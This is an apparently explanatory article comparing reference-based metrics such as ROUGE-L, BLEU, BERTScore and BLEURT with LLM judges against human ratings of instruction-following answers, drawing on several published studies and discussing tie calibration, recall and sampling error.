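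### Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration

With only three grades, many answers tie. The methods differ greatly in how often they give two answers to the same English task equal scores:

| Source of the scores | Share of pairs that tie |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 56% |
| GPT-4 with the reference | 52% |
| ROUGE-L | 36% |
| BERTScore | 10% |

ROUGE-L probably produces so many ties because one-word answers tend to score either 0 or 1. BERTScore gives different wrong words different scores, even when raters would call them equally wrong.

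Kendall's tau gives no credit for a correct tie, so Doostmohammadi and colleagues used the pairwise accuracy that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag had proposed for translation. With the same symbols as in tau-b, and T_xz for the number of pairs that tie in both sets of scores:

pairwise accuracy = (C + T_xz) / (C + D + Tₓ + T_z + T_xz)

This formula alone would be unfair to BERTScore, which ties on only 10% of pairs and so would get most of the raters' ties wrong. Tie calibration deals with this by choosing a threshold ε and treating two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than ε. The procedure has three steps:

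1. List the difference in metric score for every pair of answers.
2. Try each of these differences as ε, and calculate the pairwise accuracy each time.
3. Keep the ε with the highest accuracy.

Suppose answers A, B and C have a human grade of 3 and answer D has a 1. A metric scores them 0.90, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.75. The table shows whether the metric gets each pair right at four thresholds.

| Pair | Human raters | Metric difference | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
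|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | tie | 0.04 | wrong | right | right | right |
| C and D | C better | 0.05 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| B and C | tie | 0.06 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| A and C | tie | 0.10 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| B and D | B better | 0.11 | right | right | right | wrong |
| A and D | A better | 0.15 | right | right | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | | | 3/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 |

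Calibration gives 0.10. The metric then no longer orders C and D correctly, but it gains three ties. The results don't form a ranking, because C ties with both B and D even though B beats D.

The way ties are handled can greatly change a metric's measured accuracy. For English–German translations from 2022, expert raters gave both translations of a sentence the same score in 53% of pairs. BLEURT-20's accuracy was 0.419 without calibration and 0.568 when score differences of up to 0.09 counted as ties. A dummy metric that gave every translation the same score got 0.534.

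A constant dummy score is right on every pair that the raters tied, so the lowest sensible baseline is the share of human ties, not 0.5. Suppose 80 of 90 answers to a task are wrong and ten are right. The 90 answers make 4,005 pairs, of which 3,205 are ties, so a constant score would get 0.80.

In the extreme case, all the human grades are equal. On one of the twenty tasks, which asks for a change to a question that reverses its answer, the raters gave every output a 1. A judge that gave them all a 3 would have perfect pairwise accuracy, although it would be wrong about every output. Correlation coefficients wouldn't reveal the error either, because they are undefined when all the human grades are equal.

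A separate threshold for each task would make this worse. On a task where every pair is tied, calibration could raise ε until all pairs of scores counted as equal, and any metric would look perfect. Doostmohammadi and colleagues therefore chose one threshold per metric and language, using all the tasks together. The English thresholds were 0.061 for ROUGE-L, 0.133 for BERTScore and 0 for GPT-4.

A shared threshold has its own drawback, because the best value depends on how often human raters give ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that a BLEURT-20 threshold chosen on one year's Chinese–English translations worked poorly on the next year's. They suspect the cause was a rise in the share of human ties from 23% to 41%. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later evidence that tie calibration is unreliable, and DiIanni and Deutsch have proposed a measure that also accounts for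 the size of the differences.

### ROUGE-L falls from 0.90 to 0.48

These are the English results. The study also published Kendall's tau for each method.

| Method | Short answers: accuracy | Short answers: tau | Long answers: accuracy | Long answers: tau | All tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
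| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

On short answers, ROUGE-L was almost as accurate as GPT-4 given the reference answer. Evaluating all the tasks and models with GPT-4 cost about $100, while ROUGE-L costs practically nothing. On long answers, ROUGE-L was the least accurate of the four methods, below BERTScore.

This reversal does not show in the last column, where ROUGE-L leads BERTScore by 0.75 to 0.66. That lead depends heavily on the mixture of tasks. The averages fit a set of thirteen short-answer tasks and seven long-answer ones, since (13 × 0.896 + 7 × 0.484) / 20 is 0.752. With the same scores for each kind of task, BERTScore would lead only if at least 16 of the twenty tasks had long answers. Most requests to a chatbot are not label tasks, so the overall figures do not show that ROUGE-L is the better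 metric for instruction-following outputs in general.

The evidence that ROUGE-L does worse on long answers than on short ones is much stronger than the evidence that BERTScore beats it on long answers. ROUGE-L's accuracy and tau both fall steeply. BERTScore's lead is 0.06 on both measures, based on seven tasks with 15 inputs each, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

It's also hard to judge how bad an accuracy of 0.48 is, because the paper doesn't report how often the human raters tied on the long-answer tasks. Over all the English tasks, they tied on 56% of pairs. If the share was similar for long answers, a constant score would have been more accurate than ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GPT-4 without the reference, and nearly as accurate as GPT-4 with it. The shared threshold partly explains the low values, since a threshold fitted to each task would have raised every metric at least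 to the level of a constant score. Still, tau is positive for all four methods, so they carry some information about the quality of long answers.

The choice of measure also affects which method looks better on short answers. BERTScore has higher accuracy than GPT-4 without the reference (0.72 vs. 0.69) but lower tau (0.44 vs. 0.61). Calibration is a likely reason, because it gave BERTScore a generous threshold but couldn't help GPT-4, whose scores are already whole numbers.

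The accuracies pool all the answers to a task, which for English means 90 answers and 4,005 pairs. Only 225 of those pairs (6%) compare two answers to the same input, so none of these figures measures how well a method picks the best answer to one question. The other pairs test whether scores are comparable across inputs, as the global level does in other studies.

The outputs in the long-answer tasks that the paper discusses are still fairly short: the subject of a politician's speech, a sentence that links two given phrases, a title of under forty words, a paraphrased question and a question with its false starts removed. An email or a blog post allows far more variation than any of these, so ROUGE-L may well do worse on such requests.

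### Why overlap misleads

Even on short answers, ROUGE-L can give a wrong answer a high score. One task asks how two sentences are related, with the labels "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any wrong label shares two of its three words with the right one, so it scores about 0.67. Another task uses the labels "Plausible" and "Not plausible". If a model gives the wrong one, either precision or recall is 1 and the other is ½, so the score is again about 0.67.

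Within such a task, the ranking can still be right, because a correct label scores 1. The ranking goes wrong when a model doesn't follow the format. If the reference is "B entails A" and the model answers only "entails", it scores 0.5, less than a wrong label in the right format.

The problem is worse for averages over several tasks. A model that chose the wrong label every time would score 0.67 on these two tasks and 0 on a task with one-word labels that have nothing in common. The study's accuracies for single configurations, which presumably compare a model's answers across all the tasks, are consistent with this. For English they average 0.61 for ROUGE-L and 0.49 for BERTScore, well below the 0.75 and 0.66 within tasks, while GPT-4 with the reference hardly changes, at 0.79. A developer therefore can't find the tasks a model does worst simply by comparing their ROUGE-L scores.

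With long answers, the problem is instead that the references can't cover all the good ones, and titles are the clearest case. ROUGE-L scored titles, speech subjects and linking sentences lower than human raters did. Doostmohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of references, which are often a single sentence.

In the paraphrase task, models must reword a question as much as possible without changing its meaning, so similarity to the reference partly conflicts with the instruction. One input was "Can I bring my mountain bike with me to this national park?", and some models changed only "bring" to "take". Suppose the reference were "Am I allowed to take my mountain bike into this national park?" The output with that one-word change would share eight of its twelve words with the reference, in the same order, and get a ROUGE-L of 0.67. "Does this national park let visitors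 ride their own off-road bicycles?" changes far more of the wording and would get 0.25.

BERTScore recognises synonyms, so it would penalise the second version less, but it cannot check whether a model has changed enough words. The paper attributes one of BERTScore's weakest results to this, although it names the task about false starts there and the description fits the paraphrase task. GPT-4 made a similar mistake even though it was given the instruction, and often gave the lazy version a 3.

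Synonyms also lowered ROUGE-L's accuracy in Swedish. Models sometimes wrote *sannolikt* ("probable") when the label was *troligt* ("likely"), and ROUGE-L scored those answers 0. On short answers, its accuracy was 0.82 in Swedish and 0.90 in English.

### The judge without a reference

Removing the reference hurt GPT-4's grading more on short answers (from 0.93 to 0.69) than on long ones (from 0.58 to 0.50). A judge grading a label can compare it with the reference, but without one it must solve the task itself and can make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

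Without the reference, GPT-4's mistakes were mostly grades that were too high. It agreed with 88% of the human raters' lowest grades with the reference and only 65% without it. For the highest grade, agreement was 81% with the reference and 84% without. But on titles and other free-form answers, the reference seemed to make GPT-4 too strict with good answers that differed from it. The human raters also had the reference and may have been too strict in the same way.

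GPT-4 did much better on averages. When given the reference, it ranked the six English configurations by correctness in nearly the same order as the human raters, reversing one of the 13 pairs in which the human averages differed. The paper has no such comparison for ROUGE-L or BERTScore.

The models and the judge date from 2023 and 2024, and the best English configurations scored only 47 out of 100 for correctness. A current judge can solve most of these label tasks itself, so removing the reference would probably hurt its performance less. Current models also follow a requested format more reliably, which should help ROUGE-L on short answers. ROUGE-L is likely to remain weak on long answers, because better models and judges don't add references for tasks such as writing a title or a paraphrase.

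## Instructed summaries and question answering from documents

A source document limits what a good answer can contain. A summary of an email, or an answer taken from a Wikipedia passage, has to use the facts in that text. Two good answers should therefore share more words than two good blog posts would, which ought to help reference-based metrics.

### 300 instructions for 100 documents

Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues built riSum, a dataset of instructed summaries, for *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (2023). They took 100 English documents of 100 to 500 words from ten existing collections, including emails, news articles, research abstracts and Reddit posts. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each document. GPT-3.5 and two small models from Google's PaLM family, F-PaLM 2-S and F-PaLM 2-Sc, then responded to all 300 instructions. F-PaLM 2-Sc had extra training in following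 instructions.

One instruction is to state the purpose of an agreement mentioned in a business email. Both PaLM models answered, in almost the same words, that the purpose was to move equipment from one place to another. GPT-3.5 answered that the email doesn't specify the purpose.

At least three raters, from a pool of 14, evaluated each of the 900 answers. They first judged whether the answer followed the instruction, then rated how well it did so from 1 to 5. Under the guidelines, they were to overlook minor grammatical errors but lower the rating of an answer that was too long for its instruction.

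### How well did the raters agree?

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Over all 900 answers, alpha was 0.543 for the yes/no question and 0.114 for the ratings from 1 to 5. When the team calculated alpha separately for each instruction and averaged the results, it was 0.621 for the yes/no question and 0.319 for the ratings.

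An alpha of 0.114 would mean that two ratings of the same answer differed almost as much as ratings of two random answers, but other figures in the paper suggest that agreement was better than that. With an alpha of 0.114, averages of three ratings would keep only about 41% of the variance of individual ratings. The published standard errors imply that they kept 59% to 75%, depending on the model, which corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, but not enough to bring it down to 0.114. Such a low alpha would also limit any metric's correlation with the average ratings to about 0.53, but one method in the study reached 0.61.

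### ROUGE and BLEURT with references from stronger models

Skopek and colleagues did not trust crowdworkers to write good reference summaries, so they used two sets of references from stronger models, GPT-4 and F-PaLM 2-Lc, a larger relative of the two PaLM models. They tested BLEURT-20, the recommended version of BLEURT, and a ROUGE score that combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and a variant of ROUGE-L. They did not test BLEU or BERTScore.

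For the yes/no question, the paper reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that follows its instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For the ratings from 1 to 5, the paper reports two distances, one based on tau-b among the three answers to each instruction and one based on Pearson's r over all 900 answers. The table converts both back to correlations, but r has no sign because the paper uses absolute values.

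| Method | AUC | Tau-b | Absolute r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, GPT-4 references | 0.795 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE, F-PaLM 2-Lc references | 0.711 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| BLEURT-20, GPT-4 references | 0.785 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| BLEURT-20, F-PaLM 2-Lc references | 0.718 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Word count | 0.422 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| BARTScore | 0.684 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| PaLM 2-L, average weighted by probability | 0.778 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
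| F-PaLM 2-Lc, average of seven ratings | 0.817 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| F-PaLM 2-Lc, three copies that debate | 0.671 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The last three methods are LLM judges given the document but no reference. PaLM 2-L's score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Debate did worse than asking one model seven times.

Skopek and colleagues conclude that ROUGE and BLEURT are not effective at measuring how well models follow instructions. That conclusion is harsh on ROUGE, which with GPT-4's references had the highest tau of any method, 0.29, and an AUC within the margin of error of the best. But that tau means ROUGE put only about 65% of pairs in the right order, so no method ranked the answers well. The best judge had a clear lead only on Pearson's r, although it had the further advantage of not needing a reference.

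Longer answers did slightly worse than shorter ones. Word count had an AUC of 0.422, so a rule that preferred the shorter answer would have reached 0.578. Length can also predict preferences between chatbot answers, but here the instructions often asked for brevity.

### Three models of similar quality

The raters judged that F-PaLM 2-S followed 81% of its instructions, F-PaLM 2-Sc 85% and GPT-3.5 94%. On the 1-to-5 question, rescaled to 0–100, the three models averaged 61, 65 and 74. So this comparison has few of the easy pairs that made up two thirds of the SemScore comparison.

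Three models are also too few for a system-level correlation, since a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly. The tau in the table therefore compares answers to the same instruction, excluding nine instructions on which all three answers had the same average rating.

A baseline for this tau is a rule that ignores the text and always ranks GPT-3.5 first, F-PaLM 2-Sc second and F-PaLM 2-S third. GPT-3.5's average rank was 1.75, so it won 62.5% of its comparisons if a tie counts as half a win, and the two PaLM models had nearly equal average ranks. The rule would therefore have a tau of roughly 0.2. BLEURT-20 did no better than the rule with GPT-4's references and much worse with F-PaLM 2-Lc's.

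The AUC depends mostly on the few answers that, by majority vote, did not follow their instructions. There were about 106 of these among the 900 answers, and about ten came from GPT-3.5. Few of the pairs were easy to rank, so these results don't contradict the high correlations in the SemScore study.

### Do model-written references favour related models?

Changing which model wrote the references had a larger effect than changing the metric. ROUGE's tau fell from 0.29 with GPT-4's references to 0.07 with F-PaLM 2-Lc's. GPT-4 may have written better summaries, but the metrics may also give higher scores to answers that match the reference's style. GPT-3.5, which is from the same family as GPT-4, was the best of the three models, so a style effect would raise tau with GPT-4's references and lower it with F-PaLM 2-Lc's, which would reward answers in PaLM's style.

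To test for such a preference, Skopek and colleagues looked at the instructions where the answer a method scored highest was not among the raters' favourites. For ROUGE with F-PaLM 2-Lc's references, this happened on 48% of the instructions, and in 93.1% of those cases the highest-scoring answer came from a PaLM model.

ROUGE's 93.1% should be compared with a baseline, because two of the three answers always come from PaLM models. Every wrong choice is a PaLM answer if GPT-3.5 wrote the best answer, and half are if a PaLM model did. If each model were best equally often, random errors would pick a PaLM answer two thirds of the time. That share would be higher if GPT-3.5 were best more than a third of the time. F-PaLM 2-Lc as a judge chose a PaLM answer in about 72% of its disagreements, which is close to the baseline, while ROUGE's figure is well above it. The references therefore probably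 favoured answers from their own model family. The paper gives no such figure for GPT-4's references. A third set of references from an unrelated model would help to separate style from quality.

Skopek and colleagues recommend using a capable model as a judge rather than having it write references. F-PaLM 2-Lc had an AUC of 0.817 as a judge, compared with 0.711 and 0.718 for the metrics that used its summaries as references. A later paper on instructed summaries, *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compares 40 evaluation methods, all based on LLMs.

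### Correct answers with too many words

Instruction-tuned models usually answer factual questions in full sentences, even when the right answer is a single name. Without the extra words, such questions should suit reference-based metrics even better than summaries do. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) studied how the extra words affect the scores of Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They gave each model a question and several Wikipedia passages.

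The questions came from three datasets: Natural Questions, which contains Google searches; HotpotQA, whose questions require two passages to answer; and TopiOCQA, whose questions are part of a conversation. Reference answers average about two words in the first two datasets and eleven in the third.

Question-answering research traditionally uses two scores. Exact match is 1 if the answer and the reference are the same, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, as ROUGE-L does here, but counts shared words in any order.

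Adlakha and colleagues propose using recall alone. One HotpotQA question is about the theatre where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference answer is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca's answer repeated most of the question, named the composer, and gave the theatre as the Ars Nova Theater in New York City. Without articles, the answer has 20 words, including all three words of the reference.

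| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| F1 | 2 × 3 / (20 + 3) = 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 2 × 3 / (24 + 3) = 0.22 |
| Recall | 3 / 3 = 1 |

ROUGE-L is lower than F1 because it counts the four articles. BLEU, which the study did not include, would be about 5 out of 100 with SacreBLEU's default settings.

Four graduate students judged 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, 100 for each model on each dataset. Two students judged each answer and agreed 92% of the time, and a third judgement settled the rest. They judged 961 answers correct. Exact match accepted only 22% of these, and F1 gave only 39% of them a score of at least 0.5. (The paper also gives 39% as the share of correct answers that F1 wrongly rejected, but that share must be 61%.) Of the 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were more elaborate versions of the reference answer.

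### Recall tracks correctness better

These are the correlations with the human judgements over all 1,200 answers:

| Method | Kendall's tau-b | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, with the reference | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Recall | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| F1 | 0.402 | 0.473 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.388 | 0.459 |
| BERTScore (recall) | 0.319 | 0.388 |
| Exact match | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| BERTScore (F) | 0.261 | 0.319 |

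Ties still distort the results somewhat, although according to the paper both coefficients prevent this. The human judgements have only two values, so most pairs of answers tie. A metric that gave every answer a different score could reach a tau-b of at most about 0.57, even if it scored every correct answer above every incorrect one, while a judge that answers only yes or no can reach 1.

BERTScore's tau of 0.261 makes it look worse than it is. If BERTScore produced no ties, that tau would mean that it scored the correct answer higher in about 73% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. With half credit for ties, the comparable figure for the GPT-4 judge is about 88%. For exact match it is about 61%, even though exact match has a higher tau than BERTScore.

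BERTScore still has a problem with very short texts. In one example from the first version of the study, the reference was "yes, that is correct", but BERTScore scored "no" (0.815) higher than "yes" (0.806). Adlakha and colleagues suspect that BERT's embeddings of short strings are poor.

The choice of metric also changes which model looks best. The first version includes average scores for three of the models and for FiD, a smaller system trained separately for each dataset. These are the results for 100 Natural Questions, on a scale of 0 to 100:

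| Model | Judged correct | Recall | F1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 87.1 | 21.2 | 19.8 | 84.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 89 | 77.7 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 94.7 |
| FiD | 82 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 94.9 |
| Alpaca | 74 | 59.9 | 26.5 | 26.4 | 85.5 |

GPT-3.5 answered correctly most often but came last on F1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. FiD and Flan-T5 had both been trained on this dataset and had learned its short style of answer. Across all three datasets, the human scores differ for 17 pairs of models. The GPT-4 judge matched the human ordering for all 17 pairs and recall matched it for 16. F1 and ROUGE-L each matched it for only nine and BERTScore for eight, about as many as expected by chance.

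### BLEU on answers from documents

*RAGChecker* (2024) includes BLEU. It uses 280 pairs of answers, each from two systems that retrieved documents to answer the same query. Two annotators compared the answers in each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality. The study reports two correlation coefficients for each criterion, and the table gives their range.

| Method | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
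|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35–0.39 | 0.22–0.32 | 0.29–0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.27–0.30 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.34–0.36 |
| RAGChecker | 0.47–0.50 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.61–0.62 |
| One annotator with the other | 0.59–0.64 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.69–0.70 |

BLEU was the best of the three older metrics on correctness and the worst on completeness. That fits its reliance on precision.

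The order of these metrics varies across studies. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) also compared rankings of document-based answers and found low correlations for BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore on every quality dimension. BLEU had the highest correlation on each dimension except overall quality, where BERTScore did best.

RAGChecker's metrics compare claims instead of words, so they can match facts that are worded differently. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), RAGChecker's recall correlated very strongly with human ratings, while metrics that scored answers without a reference correlated only weakly. The sample had 96 cases, so the confidence intervals are wide.

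### What recall lets through

Adding words to an answer can never lower its recall, which is why recall is fair to the *Big Fish* answer. But a model that copied out every passage it received would also have perfect recall whenever those passages contained the reference's words.

Recall can give full marks to an answer that is partly wrong. One HotpotQA question asks which of two films, *Pond Hockey* or *I.O.U.S.A.*, is about fiscal issues. Alpaca answered *Pond Hockey*, then added that *I.O.U.S.A.* is about the national debt. The reference is "I.O.U.S.A.", so the answer gets full recall even though it names the wrong film first. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that recall is easy to exploit and that a statement and its negation may score the same. In their data, incorrect answers averaged 0.23 on recall and 0.10 on F1, compared with 0.85 and 0.45 for correct ones. Recall is therefore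 useful for comparing models that haven't been optimised for it, but training a model to maximise it would probably make answers longer without improving them.

Long answers gain more from accidental matches when the reference is also long, because a 200-word reference contains many common words that any long answer will share. Nishida, Nishida and Saito also point out in *InstructSum* that information beyond the instruction can be undesirable in a summary. Another way to handle wordy responses is to extract the short answer before scoring it, as researchers have tried in Arabic.

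Adlakha and colleagues check the extra words separately with K-Precision, the share of the response's words that appear in the source passage. On 544 answers that people had checked against a relevant passage, K-Precision had a tau-b of 0.43 with the human judgements, compared with 0.55 for a GPT-4 judge and almost zero for BERTScore between the response and the passage. K-Precision detects some invented details, but like recall, it gives full marks to a response that copies the whole passage.

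### What a source document makes easier

When a task includes a source document, a person or a strong model can write a reference answer without inventing content, and a metric can compare the model's answer with the source as well as the reference. Adlakha and colleagues made their test of correctness even easier by using only questions for which the retrieved passages included the correct passage. These tasks don't test whether a model can choose what to say without a source or write in a suitable tone.

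A more open question can have several good answers even when the model is given a passage. For "what was the watergate scandal?", the reference describes secret and often illegal activities by members of the Nixon administration. Flan-T5 called it a political scandal that led to Nixon's resignation. The human judges accepted this answer, but its recall was only 0.27 and its ROUGE-L 0.15. Recall helps when an answer contains the reference plus extra words, but it can still be low when a good answer selects different facts.

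## Choosing the better of two responses: HREF and BLEUBERI

Some uses, such as picking the best of several drafts or sorting a model's answers into good and bad training examples, need a metric that works on single answers. The usual test is to give the metric an instruction, two responses and a reference, then measure how often people preferred the response it scored higher. This is called the agreement rate, and guessing gets about 50%.

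Choosing the better of two responses is much harder than reaching a high system-level correlation, because the errors don't average out. Suppose a metric scores the better model's answer higher on only 60% of instructions, and its errors are independent. On a set of 252 instructions, the number in the SemScore study, it would still have about a 99.9% chance of scoring the better model's answers higher on most of them.

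Two studies, HREF and BLEUBERI, ran this test on broad sets of everyday requests, and their results seem at first to conflict. In HREF, ROUGE agreed with people on 60.3% of pairs. In BLEUBERI, BLEU agreed with people on 74.2% of pairs, close to the rate of large networks trained on human preferences.

### HREF: 1,752 pairs balanced for length

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 438 instructions in eleven categories. Eight categories, including brainstorming and summarisation, come from No Robots, a public collection of instructions and answers written by people. Hired experts wrote the instructions and answers for the other three, which concern scientific texts. The human-written answers served as references.

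For each instruction, the team took responses from four models in a pool of 32 and paired each with the answer of a fixed baseline model, Llama-3.1-405B. Two of the four responses were longer than the baseline's and two were shorter. Strong models often write longer answers than weak ones, so in unbalanced data a rule that always picks the longer response can do well without any information about quality.

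Four annotators from a group of sixteen judged each of the 1,752 pairs. They could call a tie but did so only 4.9% of the time. Unlike the raters in the SemScore and Natural Instructions studies, they never saw the references.

To score a method, Lyu and colleagues compare its choice with the majority choice of three annotators, and average over the four ways of leaving one annotator out. They score people in the same way, by comparing each annotator with the other three. Without ties, a pair can have these results:

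| How the four annotators split | Method that picks the majority's answer | Average annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 to 2 | 50% for either answer | 0% |

The scoring rule puts the annotators in the last row at a disadvantage. When the four annotators split evenly, each one disagrees with the majority of the other three, while a method gets half credit whichever response it picks. The overall rate for people, 67.0%, is therefore not the highest score a method could reach. If we ignore the few ties, it implies that a method that always picked the majority's answer would score between 84% and 95%. The paper describes its best single judge, which scored 67.9%, as outperforming humans, but this means that the judge predicted three annotators' choices slightly better than a fourth annotator did, under a rule that favours the judge.

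### ROUGE does well on closed questions and fails on classification

The RoBERTa method below works like SemScore but uses a different underlying model. It picks the response closer to the reference. The judge is Llama-3.1-70B. All figures are agreement rates in per cent.

| Category | Always the shorter | ROUGE | RoBERTa | Judge | Judge with reference | One annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
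| Brainstorming | 43.8 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 61.6 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Closed questions | 65.6 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Extraction | 57.6 | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Generation | 49.0 | 58.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
| Rewriting | 45.5 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
| Summarisation | 56.6 | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
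| Classification | 52.9 | 50.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Fact checking | 57.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Synthesis of several documents | 42.8 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 53.5 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| All | 53.2 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 67.0 |

Random choice scored 48.2% overall, slightly below 50% because a random pick between two responses can't match a tie. Its score ranged from 41.1% to 54.9% across categories, even though random choice is no better at one kind of task than another. Differences of a few points within one category therefore mean little. The average category has about 160 pairs, and the four pairs for each instruction share a baseline answer.

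ROUGE's 60.3% corresponds to a tau of about 0.2 and is slightly above the 59.4% that GPT-4 gets when judging without a reference. ROUGE does best, at about 70%, on closed questions, rewriting and fact checking. A closed question comes with a text that contains the answer, so good responses share words with the reference. But always picking the shorter response gets 65.6% on closed questions, so ROUGE is less than five points better than length alone. ROUGE's 70.4% on rewriting is more impressive, because length doesn't help there.

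The result for Classification, exactly 50.0%, is surprising because ROUGE-L did very well on the label tasks in Natural Instructions. The models there had learned to reply with only a label, whereas chat models put the label in a sentence, which is probably one reason for the difference. For example, one of HREF's requests asks whether the title "Hide and Seek" sounds childish or mature. If the reference were "That sounds childish", the wrong answer "That sounds mature" would score 0.67, while the right answer "The title suggests a childish poem" would score only 0.22.

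Neither ROUGE (52.4%) nor RoBERTa (48.4%) worked well on brainstorming, the most open category. The judge scored 65.3% there without a reference and slightly less with one. On open questions, choosing the shorter response did better than every method in the table, including an annotator.

### A composite chosen on its own test data

The highest agreement rate in the paper, 69.4%, comes from a composite whose method depends on the category. It uses RoBERTa for open questions and fact checking, the judge without a reference for brainstorming and summarisation, and the judge with a reference for everything else. Lyu and colleagues picked the method with the highest agreement in each category, then reported the composite's agreement on the same annotations they had used to pick the methods.

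Picking the highest of several noisy measurements inflates the result. If three methods were equally good and their measured rates varied independently with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the three would exceed the true rate by 1.7 points on average. The composite's lead over the judge with a reference is 1.5 points, so selection alone could explain it. Choosing the methods on half of the instructions and scoring them on the other half would avoid this inflation.

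The choice matters because HREF then uses the composite to rank models on 4,258 other instructions. gpt4all-13b-snoozy, one of the weaker models, has an overall win rate of 9.9% against the 405B baseline. On open questions, where RoBERTa decides, its win rate is 90.2%, while Mistral-Large, second overall, gets 58.8%. On brainstorming, where the Llama judge decides, the two models get 0.7% and 54.5%. This may be because a weak model's one-sentence answer can resemble a short human-written reference more closely than a thorough answer does. RoBERTa agreed with people on 60.5% of the open-question pairs, but that level of agreement can still produce a misleading ranking if the errors all favour the same kind of model.

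None of the 37 models in the same ranking had an overall win rate above 50%, and the average was about 25%. Always picking the 405B model's answer, a baseline the study lacks, might therefore match the annotators at least as often as ROUGE did. This is a rough guess, because the win rates came from the composite rather than from people, and the pool of models was somewhat different.

### BLEUBERI: BLEU on Chatbot Arena votes

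Chang and colleagues took their pairs from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. They removed ties and very short or long texts, then sampled about 900 pairs. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had nine language models write them. Some models refused some requests, which left 889 pairs.

The study compares BLEU with two reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score a response without a reference.

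| Method | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section. The latest version, which Chang and colleagues posted in October 2025, still contains both. BLEU trails the reward model by about 12 of 889 votes under the first figure and about 30 under the second. The 95% interval for BLEU's rate is roughly three points either way, so BLEU's lead over the length rule is secure, but whether it matches the reward model depends partly on which figure is right.

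When the only reference was written by Claude, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with the votes about as often as BLEU did. The average of the standardised BLEU and reward-model scores agreed with the votes more often than either score alone, so the two must make some different mistakes. Neither study tested BLEURT, and HREF did not test BLEU or BERTScore either.

#### More references, or better ones?

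BLEU's agreement rose as the number of references grew from one to five, which gave each response more ways to match. But the quality of the references changed along with their number. The set of two came from Gemini, which did relatively poorly alone, and DeepSeek-V3. The team then added o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max in that order, so Claude, one of the best sources, was included only from four references onwards. All five together gained about two points at most over a single reference by Claude or GPT-4o, which is within the sampling error.

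Reference quality made a clearer difference. With references written by the tiny Qwen model, BLEU did four points worse than the rule that picks the longer response.

#### Long references turn BLEU into a length rule

Gemini topped the Chatbot Arena ranking at the time, but its references worked less well than Claude's. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this difference in length and BLEU's agreement with the votes. They suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful signal.

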